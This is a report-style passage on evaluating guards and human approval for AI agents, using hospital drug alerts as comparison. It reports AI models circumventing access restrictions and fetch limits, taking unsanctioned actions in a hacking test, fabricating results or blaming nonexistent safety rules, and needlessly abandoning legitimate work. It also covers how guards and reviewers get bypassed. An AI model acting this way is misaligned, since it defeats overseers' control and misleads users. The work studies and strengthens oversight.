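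### Anthropic's review of unintended actions

Agents have got past real restrictions too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts unintended actions by its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
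- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

The last two are the closest to substitution, because Claude found another way after meeting a restriction. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact", and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. Even so, it cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

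These cases show that such actions happen, but not how often. To calculate a rate, Anthropic would also have to count the times Claude met a restriction and stopped, asked or took a safe route, which a collection of incidents leaves out. The collection also depends on where people looked for incidents.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The test was a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use.

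A very large total can make a problem look rarer than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million is not a useful rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access.

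The same problem affects a figure in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Monitoring showed that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If only one response in 1,000 met a restriction, the model could have circumvented almost 10% of the restrictions it met. A blocked-route test avoids this problem by dividing the number of circumventions by the number of blocks.

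### What changes when the guard gives a reason

*LEANGUARD* measured what happened after a guard blocked an agent. It tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, using simulated customers. Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with no guard, with a guard that told the agent only that its tool call had not run, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

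| | No guard | Block only | Block with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that a judge flagged for breaking the policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Blocked calls | n/a | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | n/a | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions that later succeeded | n/a | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The guard reduced task completion by 3.8 percentage points when it gave no reason for blocking an action, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The drop was smaller when the guard gave a reason, and could be due to chance. But the difference between these two conditions could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the task results alone don't show that giving a reason helps.

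The evidence on recovery is stronger. The last row shows the share of actions that went through after the agent had met the missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer's account. This share rose from 5.5% to 9.1% when the guard gave its reason (p = 0.02). Agents also made fewer attempts per blocked action, about 1.4 instead of 1.6.

Many of the blocked actions should never go ahead, so a recovery rate of 9.1% is not as bad as it looks. For example, if a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse or offer something else. The figure also doesn't show what the agent did after the other 91% of blocks. It could have stopped, asked a question, substituted another action or given a false report.

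The guard stopped every call its rules forbade, but the rules covered only part of the written policy. To look for other violations, the researchers had the largest Qwen model judge each run against the full policy, then audited the 88 runs it flagged in the condition with reasons. Some involved requirements the rules didn't cover, and some involved mistaken evidence of the customer's consent. Others were judging errors, including 18 roaming activations that were allowed because the phone was abroad. The share of runs flagged fell from 9.7% to 6.5%, but that share also includes judging errors and failures the rules did cover, so failures they didn't cover could still have increased.

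Each model did each task only once per condition, and the runs could diverge before any block. Unlike the other models, the largest completed fewer tasks when the guard gave a reason (71.2%, against 75.9%). But it had received no blocks in 35 of the 43 tasks that it completed only when the guard gave no reason, so the reasons can't explain those 35 results. Continuing saved runs from the moment of the block would remove this noise.

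A guard could also suggest a correction. The researchers wrote a program to search for small changes that would make a blocked call acceptable, and ran it on 252 blocks caused by wrong input values. It found a change for 88 of them and proved that the rules would allow it. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the tests, so the agents never saw the suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had made the same correction itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. This difference is encouraging, but agents may find corrections more often in easier tasks.

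### The case for hiding the reason

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, argue against telling the model that it was blocked. In their system, a language model plans the steps of a task and separate software carries them out. If the guard blocks a step, the model can't tell the block from an ordinary tool failure. They worry that a model that sees each refusal can learn the guard's limits by trial and error, especially if an attacker is directing it. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers adapted to 12 defences and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time.

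Hiding the reason for a block could also encourage the agent to try a substitute. Without asking the user, KAIJU has a model plan a replacement when a step fails. The model may change the inputs, choose another tool, or skip the step. If KAIJU treats blocked steps like failed ones, it will look for another way to do something that it perhaps should not do at all.

Both sides could be right, because *LEANGUARD* measured recovery mainly with ordinary customers, while Nasr and colleagues studied attackers. Whether to give the agent a reason for the block may depend on the rule. Giving a reason is safest when the agent can satisfy the rule only by doing what the rule is for. In *LEANGUARD*'s design, for example, a customer's consent has to come from a trusted confirmation screen, so an attacker gains little from learning that the customer must confirm. But if a rule only checks for forbidden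 words, the agent can learn from the reason which words to avoid.

An experiment could show whether a guard should tell a particular agent why it blocked an action. Testers would save each run at the block and continue it with one of three messages: the full reason, a plain refusal or a generic tool error. Half of the tasks would be legitimate, and half would contain an attacker's instructions. The testers would count recoveries and lost work in the legitimate tasks, successful attacks in the others, and substitutions and false reports in both. They would have to allow many attempts, because an agent needs time to learn a guard's limits, and a short test would make giving the reason look safer than it is. If the full reason led to more recoveries without more successful attacks, the guard should give it.

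A guard can also end the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The agent then can't try a substitute action or probe the guard, but the rest of the task is left undone. Ending the task may be worthwhile for a rare and serious event, but not for a duplicate painkiller order.

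### When the agent misreports what happened

An agent can make a false report without a tool call, so a guard that checks only tool calls can't stop it. *LEANGUARD* reports evidence of this gap from a separate set of attack tests. When the harm was in the agent's reply, attacks on customer-service and travel agents succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, July 2026) examines what agents tell users when a tool fails silently, reporting success but returning an empty, incomplete or garbled result. The study tested broken tools, not guard blocks. Four older models, two from the GPT-4o family and two from Llama 3, each answered 30 routine requests under four kinds of failure.

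In 56.6% of the 396 usable runs, the agent did what Singh calls fabrication, usually by presenting the failure as a finding that no data existed. It admitted the failure in 43.2%. Singh counted it as fabrication when an agent replied that no profile data was available for a user, but as honest when an agent replied that it was unable to retrieve a profile and that the data might not be available. An empty list can also mean there really are no records. The 56.6% therefore depends heavily on the definition, but the distinction matters in a hospital, where "no recorded allergies" and "I could not read the allergy list" should lead to different orders.

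In one run, the agent blamed a restriction that did not exist, which Singh calls an unfaithful safety refusal. These refusals rose from one run in 396 (0.25%) to 15 in 380 (3.95%) after Singh added a general instruction to prioritize privacy and data security. For example, one agent replied that privacy and security protocols prevented it from accessing a patient's allergy history, although nothing in its instructions or tools restricted access to that record. Nine of the 15 cases involved the medical-record tool. A hospital that counted blocks from the agent's messages would include these refusals, even though no guard had blocked the agent.

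Singh excluded another 84 runs, mostly because the agent had reached its step limit. Llama models produced 81 of them, and Singh reports that these models tended to get stuck in retry loops. A blocked-route test should keep such runs, because retrying is one of the responses it measures.

In October, *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens when a tool does report that it found nothing, which is also not a safety block. The researchers removed the passages containing the answers to 557 questions from a search index. A normal search tool then returned irrelevant passages, while their tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results.

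Three of the agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, mostly accepted this message. On average, they admitted not knowing the answer on 83.7% of questions, up from 24.4%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Search-R1, a small model trained to use search, almost never admitted not knowing. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that the search had not returned.

Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly answered from memory. They said they didn't know in only 3.2% of cases, up from 1.4% with the normal tool. An answer from memory can be useful, but Opus 5.5 was wrong about as often as it was right, and a user who expects an answer based on the search may not know to check it. Telling the models at the start of the task to answer "unknown" if they had no evidence worked better than the tool's message, but they still said they didn't know in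 only 17.3% of cases.

The wording of the message also mattered. Among the three agents that mostly complied, 79.5% of responses admitted not knowing after a bare code, 83.7% after an explanation, and 92.5% after an explanation that also suggested trying another search or answering "unknown". A guard's message may work better if it gives a safe next step as well as the reason. But Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly responded to any of the messages, so a hospital should test the model it plans to use rather than assume that *LEANGUARD*'s results with Qwen models will apply.

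### How agents differ from nurses

Nurses who work around a barcode scanner are under pressure to finish because patients are waiting and the drug round is full. Agents that work around a guard are also under pressure to finish, which can come from their training and instructions. Guerin and Guerin give "never give up, always retry" as an example of what developers tell their agents.

An agent can try again within seconds, so a small risk per attempt adds up quickly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a harmful substitution, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This makes a retry limit, like the one in the guard that Naik and colleagues tested, especially useful for agents.

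Testers should place some blocks late in long tasks, because Guerin and Guerin warn that a long history can degrade a model's output. Dutch nurses used more workarounds in the evening than in the morning, but agents don't tire, so testers have no such reason to test them at different times of day.

Testers can also return an agent to the moment before a block and rerun it with only the block changed. The Dutch researchers could not do this with nurses, so they could not tell whether workarounds caused errors or whether rushed nurses were more prone to both. The results may apply well beyond the test, because a hospital may run copies of the same model on every ward, and a harmful substitution that one copy makes is likely to recur in the others.

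Knowing about a test can change behaviour. Some Norwegian nurses said they scanned because someone was watching, and an agent may act differently if it takes a task to be a simulation. Anthropic checked for this after one of its security incidents by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

Koppel and colleagues relied partly on nurses' own explanations of why they used workarounds. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be unreliable, but testers can remove a suspected cause and rerun the agent from the same point to see whether its behaviour changes.

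## Checking whether human approval still works

Some guards send a risky action to a person for approval instead of blocking it, and that person's answer may depend on how many requests came before. Suppose the medication agent drafts 200 orders a day for one doctor to sign, and one order in 500 is dangerous. The doctor would see a dangerous order about once every two and a half days. Signing every order unread would be right 99.8% of the time and would save hours of reading, so the doctor could easily fall into that habit, and the record would still show that a doctor had approved every order.

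### Why doctors override most drug alerts

Around 2003, doctors at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam complained that their ordering software produced too many useless alerts, and admitted that they often dismissed alerts unread. The project leader who received the complaints recalls this in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). A review of 17 papers, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. At one hospital, they overrode 90% of alerts overall but only 27% of those for serious overdoses.

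Override rates have stayed high. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found rates of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the average for drug interaction alerts at about 80%.

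Many of these overrides are correct. In two studies that van der Sijs describes, more than a third of the alerts were false alarms. An alert can also be accurate but unhelpful, for example when the patient has already taken the two drugs together safely or when no good alternative exists. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. Obeying an alert can also be a mistake if the patient needed the drug.

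The table shows how much the results vary by type of alert, using the lowest and highest figures from the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The studies used different criteria, which explains some of the spread. Even so, the override rate is a poor guide to whether doctors are making mistakes. A hospital has to read a sample of the overrides to find out. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often. It classed 68% of the 496 overrides as appropriate. Most of the others exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

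Few studies have tracked what happens to patients after doctors override an alert. In three that van der Sijs cites, harm followed between 2% and 6% of overrides. Two of the three also assessed whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. The risk from a single override is small, but at the higher rate, a hospital where doctors override 1,000 alerts a week could still have eight preventable injuries a week.

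### A stronger block and four delayed treatments

A hospital can respond by making an important alert harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia medical centres, published in 2010. Their alert covered the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. Unlike many alerts that doctors dismiss, this one was about a real danger. Strom told Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, that this was one of very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

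The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. In one, the software blocked orders for the second drug unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both. The researchers deliberately made this step inconvenient. The clinician had to call the pharmacy to continue, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The other group kept the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

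The near hard stop had a large effect on prescribing. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the near hard stop, 57.2% of alerts were successful (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% with the usual procedure (20 of 148).

After about six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

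The ten-minute measure could not have revealed the problem, because the trial counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed. The near hard stop produced about 85 more successes than the usual procedure would have (43.7% of 194), or roughly 21 for each delay the researchers found. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have bled, which these figures don't show.

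In the trial, the block worked on its target but caused lost work elsewhere. Bell and colleagues mention another alert with a harmful side effect. It was meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery, but surgical infections rose after it was introduced. A test of a hard stop on the medication agent should follow each blocked order until the patient has received the right treatment.

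### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people catch a dangerous command from a programming agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew that this was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

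The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated check in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from those counts.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
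| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the automated check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone. People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. A human reviewer may therefore add less protection behind an automated check than the separate catch rates suggest, because both tend to miss the same commands.

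Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits with approval becoming a habit, but testers who had seen many prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster. Only randomizing when each tester saw the command would rule that out.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than developers would. These conditions could have lowered the human catch rate, although the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the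 sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average.

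The task was easier because bad actions were common, the session was short, and each prompt described the action in everyday language. But the two catch rates measure different things, because some participants may have welcomed an unrequested action. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action themselves, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is far less serious than approving a destructive command.

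### Too many prompts or too little information

Fatigue during a session can't be the main reason Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, or they may not have understood what the commands would do.

Approval prompts often give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that 31 involved an approval prompt that did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The doctor who signs the medication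 agent's orders has the same difficulty if the prompt shows the drug and dose but not the patient's kidney function.

The number of prompts matters too, though perhaps not because people slowly get used to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to compare two explanations for ignored alerts. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they have time to sort through, or each alert may lose its effect as they grow used to it.

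The results favoured the first explanation. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, which would reduce an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But when the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months, acceptance fell steadily only for a flu-vaccine reminder, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out habit, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to another alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

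If overload is the cause, requiring approval for harmless actions can make people worse at judging the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at the 50th request and eventually a minimum of 20%.

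When the simulated reviewer was asked to review every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42%, the lowest figure for that reviewer, when only the riskiest 64% of actions needed review and the rest ran without it. The result depends on the fatigue assumed in the simulation, so it shows only that asking less often could be safer. The simulated reviewer also started out perfect, unlike the people in Anthropic's study, and two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in normal use.

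In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts did not help people block unrequested actions. One group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on each action individually. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. Some participants joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

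### Permissions that users have widened

A person can't catch a dangerous request that never produces a prompt. Anthropic's usage data suggest that this is common:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking.
- Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.
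- Sixty-two percent had at some point turned prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.
- A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule that allows Python is broader than it looks, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, and the user has in effect approved those actions in advance.

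When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People are evidently willing to refuse an agent when they have a decision worth thinking about. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two figures don't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the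 purpose of working faster.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, unless many people read carefully and still don't recognize the danger. But the answers and the catch rate came from different people, and nobody tested whether those who claimed to read carefully did so. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A guard that stops asking after a user has approved ten similar requests could permanently allow actions the user approved only because they were tired.

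### Planting dangerous requests

A hospital can test its reviewers by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests into their normal work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output for this purpose, because missing one is direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has worsened.

For the medication agent, a dummy might be an order for ten times the usual dose, or an order meant for a different patient. The software must discard the dummy whether the doctor approves or rejects it, then immediately tell the doctor it was a test. Otherwise, the doctor might think the patient was about to receive the drug.

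Testers should pair each dummy with a harmless look-alike, such as the same drug at the correct dose. Otherwise a doctor who rejects half of all orders at random would seem to catch half of the dangerous ones. Testers should also randomize when each request appears, so that doctors who see one late in the day don't differ systematically from those who see one early. The table gives invented results for 360 planted requests.

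| Orders already reviewed that day | Dangerous requests caught | Look-alikes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| 21–100 | 27 of 60 (45%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| More than 100 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |

Here the doctors lose most of their ability to tell dangerous orders from safe ones as the day goes on. The approval rate would hardly show this decline, because dangerous orders are so rare. With only 60 requests in each row, the true catch rate in the last row could be from about 12% to 32%. Even if doctors caught 30 dummies out of 30, they could be missing nearly one in ten dangerous orders.

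Planting too many requests would spoil the test. A doctor who reviews 1,000 orders a week sees about two that are really dangerous, so even one dummy a week raises that number by half. Thirty doctors who each received one dummy and one look-alike a week would complete the table in six weeks. The hospital should tell them beforehand that there will be tests, but not when. The warning may make them more careful than usual, so the true catch rate could be lower than the measured one.

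Testers also need to know whether a doctor could have recognized the danger from the prompt. They can show the same requests to a few colleagues who have plenty of time and know that some are dangerous. If the colleagues catch a wrong-patient order that busy doctors miss, the busy doctors probably lacked time or attention. If the colleagues also miss it, the prompt probably leaves out information they need, such as the reason for the order.

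Finally, the hospital should count the permissions that users have widened, including "always allow" rules and sessions with prompts turned off, and use the count to correct the catch rate. If a quarter of dangerous actions occur in sessions without prompts, and people catch 13.6% of the rest, human approval stops only about 10% of all dangerous actions (0.75 × 13.6%). It stops even fewer if "always allow" rules let some through in the remaining sessions.

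## Comparing agents with and without the guard

A guard can stop many bad actions and still leave the agent's work no safer if other failures take their place. To check for this, testers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the guard and count all failures in both sets of runs.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the hospital wants to test the guard on its medication agent. It copies its record system, fills the copy with invented patients, and writes 200 requests for which its pharmacists have agreed on the correct orders. The agent handles every request several times under each condition, or "arm". The arms use the same model, instructions and tools, and every run starts from the same saved records, so an order left over from one run can't affect the next. Each run continues to the end of the task even after an error, so the exposure effect doesn't distort the comparison.

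Scoring software can accidentally treat runs with the guard differently from runs without it. The airline simulation that Reddy and colleagues used scores a run by repeating the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the database. That copy has no guard, so a cancellation the guard had blocked could have gone through during scoring. The researchers avoided this by removing blocked actions from the record before scoring.

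Agents are inconsistent, so each task needs several runs. Without a guard, the airline agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but it succeeded all five times on only 8.0% of tasks. Extra runs of one task are weaker evidence than extra tasks, because a hard task tends to go wrong every time. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing a new list of tasks at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, and keeping each task's runs from both arms together. It recalculates the difference between the arms for each draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences give the confidence interval.

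Testers should decide what counts as a failure, and how serious each type is, before the first run. Otherwise they could adjust the definitions to suit the results. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues did this for agents that write radiology records in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Three radiologists agreed on the permitted, required and forbidden statements for each case, and on the severity of its typical error. The team then tested the scoring program on two scripted runs per case, requiring it to pass the correct run and catch the error in the other.

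Reviewers should not know whether the run they are scoring used the guard. Testers can remove the guard's messages from the record, or show reviewers only the final orders and the agent's last message to the doctor. The radiology team avoided the problem by having a program compare the agent's statements with the answer key.

Finally, testers need to count all failures, not only those the guard's rules cover. In the medical-records test by Hong and colleagues, the share of runs that broke at least one of the guard's 23 rules necessarily fell from 23% to zero. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) checked runs from the same test against rules that covered more of the written policy. It found violations in 57.7% of runs without the guard and 55.7% with it.

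But the wider rules were too strict to measure harm well. They flagged 85 of the 86 guarded runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Across all the runs, the two rules that were triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before a change. A hospital would learn more about harm by comparing the final orders with the correct ones.

### Adding an arm in which the guard only records

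In a recording arm, the guard lets every action run but records which ones it would have blocked. Testers can compare what happens after the same kind of mistake with and without a block. Suppose the medication agent orders an excessive dose in both arms. In the recording arm the order goes through and the agent moves on, but in the blocking arm it has to do something else. If wrong schedules and wrong-patient orders are more common after that point in the blocking arm, the block probably caused some of them.

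The recording arm also shows which tasks the guard could affect. Reddy and colleagues found that success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a rule fired. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. This suggests that the rules caused the improvement. However, the researchers could identify the 26 tasks only from the guarded runs, and the guard may have influenced which tasks those were. A recording arm would have identified them from runs in which the guard did not intervene.

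An arm with no guard is still useful, because installing a guard can change the agent's behaviour even if it never blocks anything. Hong and colleagues had to add inputs to six of the eight medical tools so that their guard had enough information to check the rules. To keep these inputs from influencing the unguarded agent, they paused it at each affected call and asked the model to repeat the call with the extra input. They used the answer to check the rules, then rewound the run and continued with the original call. But in 10% of GPT-5's airline runs, the model did not reproduce the call, so they could not tell whether the agent had broken a rule.

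### AgentGuard's 600 runs

*AgentGuard* measured lost work as well as failures. The researchers gave Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 programming tasks. Each task had several steps, and the researchers planted a problem in one of them, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent did every task three times with the guard and three times without it, starting each run from a fresh copy of the same project. Three people reviewed all 600 runs.

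A run counted as abnormal if the agent went beyond the task, damaged the project or its surroundings, recovered unsafely from an error, or reported something the evidence did not support. For a full success, the agent had to avoid all of these, handle the planted problem correctly and finish all the legitimate work that was still possible.

| Outcome | No guard | Guard | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
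|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (28.3 to 47.0) |
| All legitimate work finished | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to 3.0) |
| Some legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (12.7 to 26.7) |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (5.3 to 21.7) |

The guard prevented far more abnormal behaviour than it caused, but it made the agent give up too easily. Overall, it helped by the researchers' measure of full success. The agent finished less work with the guard, though that drop could be chance, so a developer who cares more about finished work than about abnormal behaviour might still prefer the agent without it.

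The reviewers also judged how the guard had changed each of the 300 guarded runs. They found that it made 129 runs safer and seven less safe. The net gain of 122 runs is close to the fall of 127 in abnormal runs, from 207 to 80. In 55 runs, the guard caused the agent to leave some legitimate work undone, and in 29 of these it also prevented something abnormal. The agent had often stopped altogether when it could have skipped the unsafe step and carried on.

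AgentGuard consists of 15 written instructions, such as not to weaken a failing test unless the task calls for it. The agent loads the ones that seem relevant before it acts, but AgentGuard does not block any actions. The results therefore show that advice can change what an agent tries to do, but they don't cover what it does when software stops it, which is when substitution would occur.

The instructions appeared in the record of each guarded run, so the reviewers knew which arm they were scoring. Their close agreement doesn't rule out bias, because all three could have expected the guard to help. The planted problems also make the results hard to apply to ordinary work. If only one task in 50 contained such a problem, the guard would have much less to prevent. The agent might also refuse legitimate work less often, but the study included no ordinary tasks to test this.

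The results by task may hide some displacement. Abnormal behaviour occurred only without the guard in 41 tasks, only with it in three, in both arms in 33 and in neither in 23. In one of the 33, the agent might have rewritten a failing test without the guard. With the guard, it might have left the test alone but falsely reported that the test had passed. The study would count the task as abnormal in both arms, even though one failure had replaced another. To detect this, reviewers would have to count each type of failure separately in each arm.

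### When rules raise task success

Reddy and colleagues found that an airline agent failed fewer tasks with a guard than without one, so the guard did more than replace some failures with others. The guard had four rules: the agent could not cancel a ticket that didn't qualify, change the number of passengers, break the baggage policy, or change a record it had not read. In 250 runs per arm, the guard raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, an increase of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat of the test with 750 new runs per arm found almost the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

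This is probably because a silent wrong cancellation makes the task fail for good, whereas a blocked agent can still tell the customer that the ticket doesn't qualify. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks on which it succeeded all five times rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

This is the strongest evidence against the general claim that rule-based guards do more harm than good. A run succeeded only if the database was right at the end, so a wrong change counted as a failure whether or not a rule covered it. Even so, the guard may have replaced some failures with new ones. Failed runs fell from 176 to 145, but the guard could have prevented 31 failures and caused none, or prevented 50 and caused 19. The researchers did not break down the remaining failures by type, so it is unclear how many were of types the rules did not target. A score based on the database could also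 miss a false statement to the customer.

The evidence that each rule helped is weaker. The researchers also tested a set of five rules, removing one at a time. Removing the cancellation rule lowered success by two points, while removing any of the others raised it by three to six. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they suggest that a shorter list might work at least as well. The researchers believe the cancellation rule accounts for almost all of the improvement. All 161 of its blocks were correct, but a two-point drop seems too small to fit that view.

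Rules like these are useful only where the tools would otherwise carry out a forbidden action. In a simulated shop whose tools already rejected forbidden requests, success fell from 62.5% without the guard to 57.8% with it. The drop could be due to chance, though a faulty rule that blocked corrected requests explains much of it. The measured benefit also depends on which tasks are chosen. On eight airline tasks chosen because they contained many violations, the guard raised success by 30 percentage points, more than twice the increase on the full set.

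GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also did better with the airline rules, succeeding in 71.6% of runs with them and 61.2% without them. The researchers did not repeat this test, and the true increase could be close to zero. On three tasks where rules fired, the model did worse with the guard.

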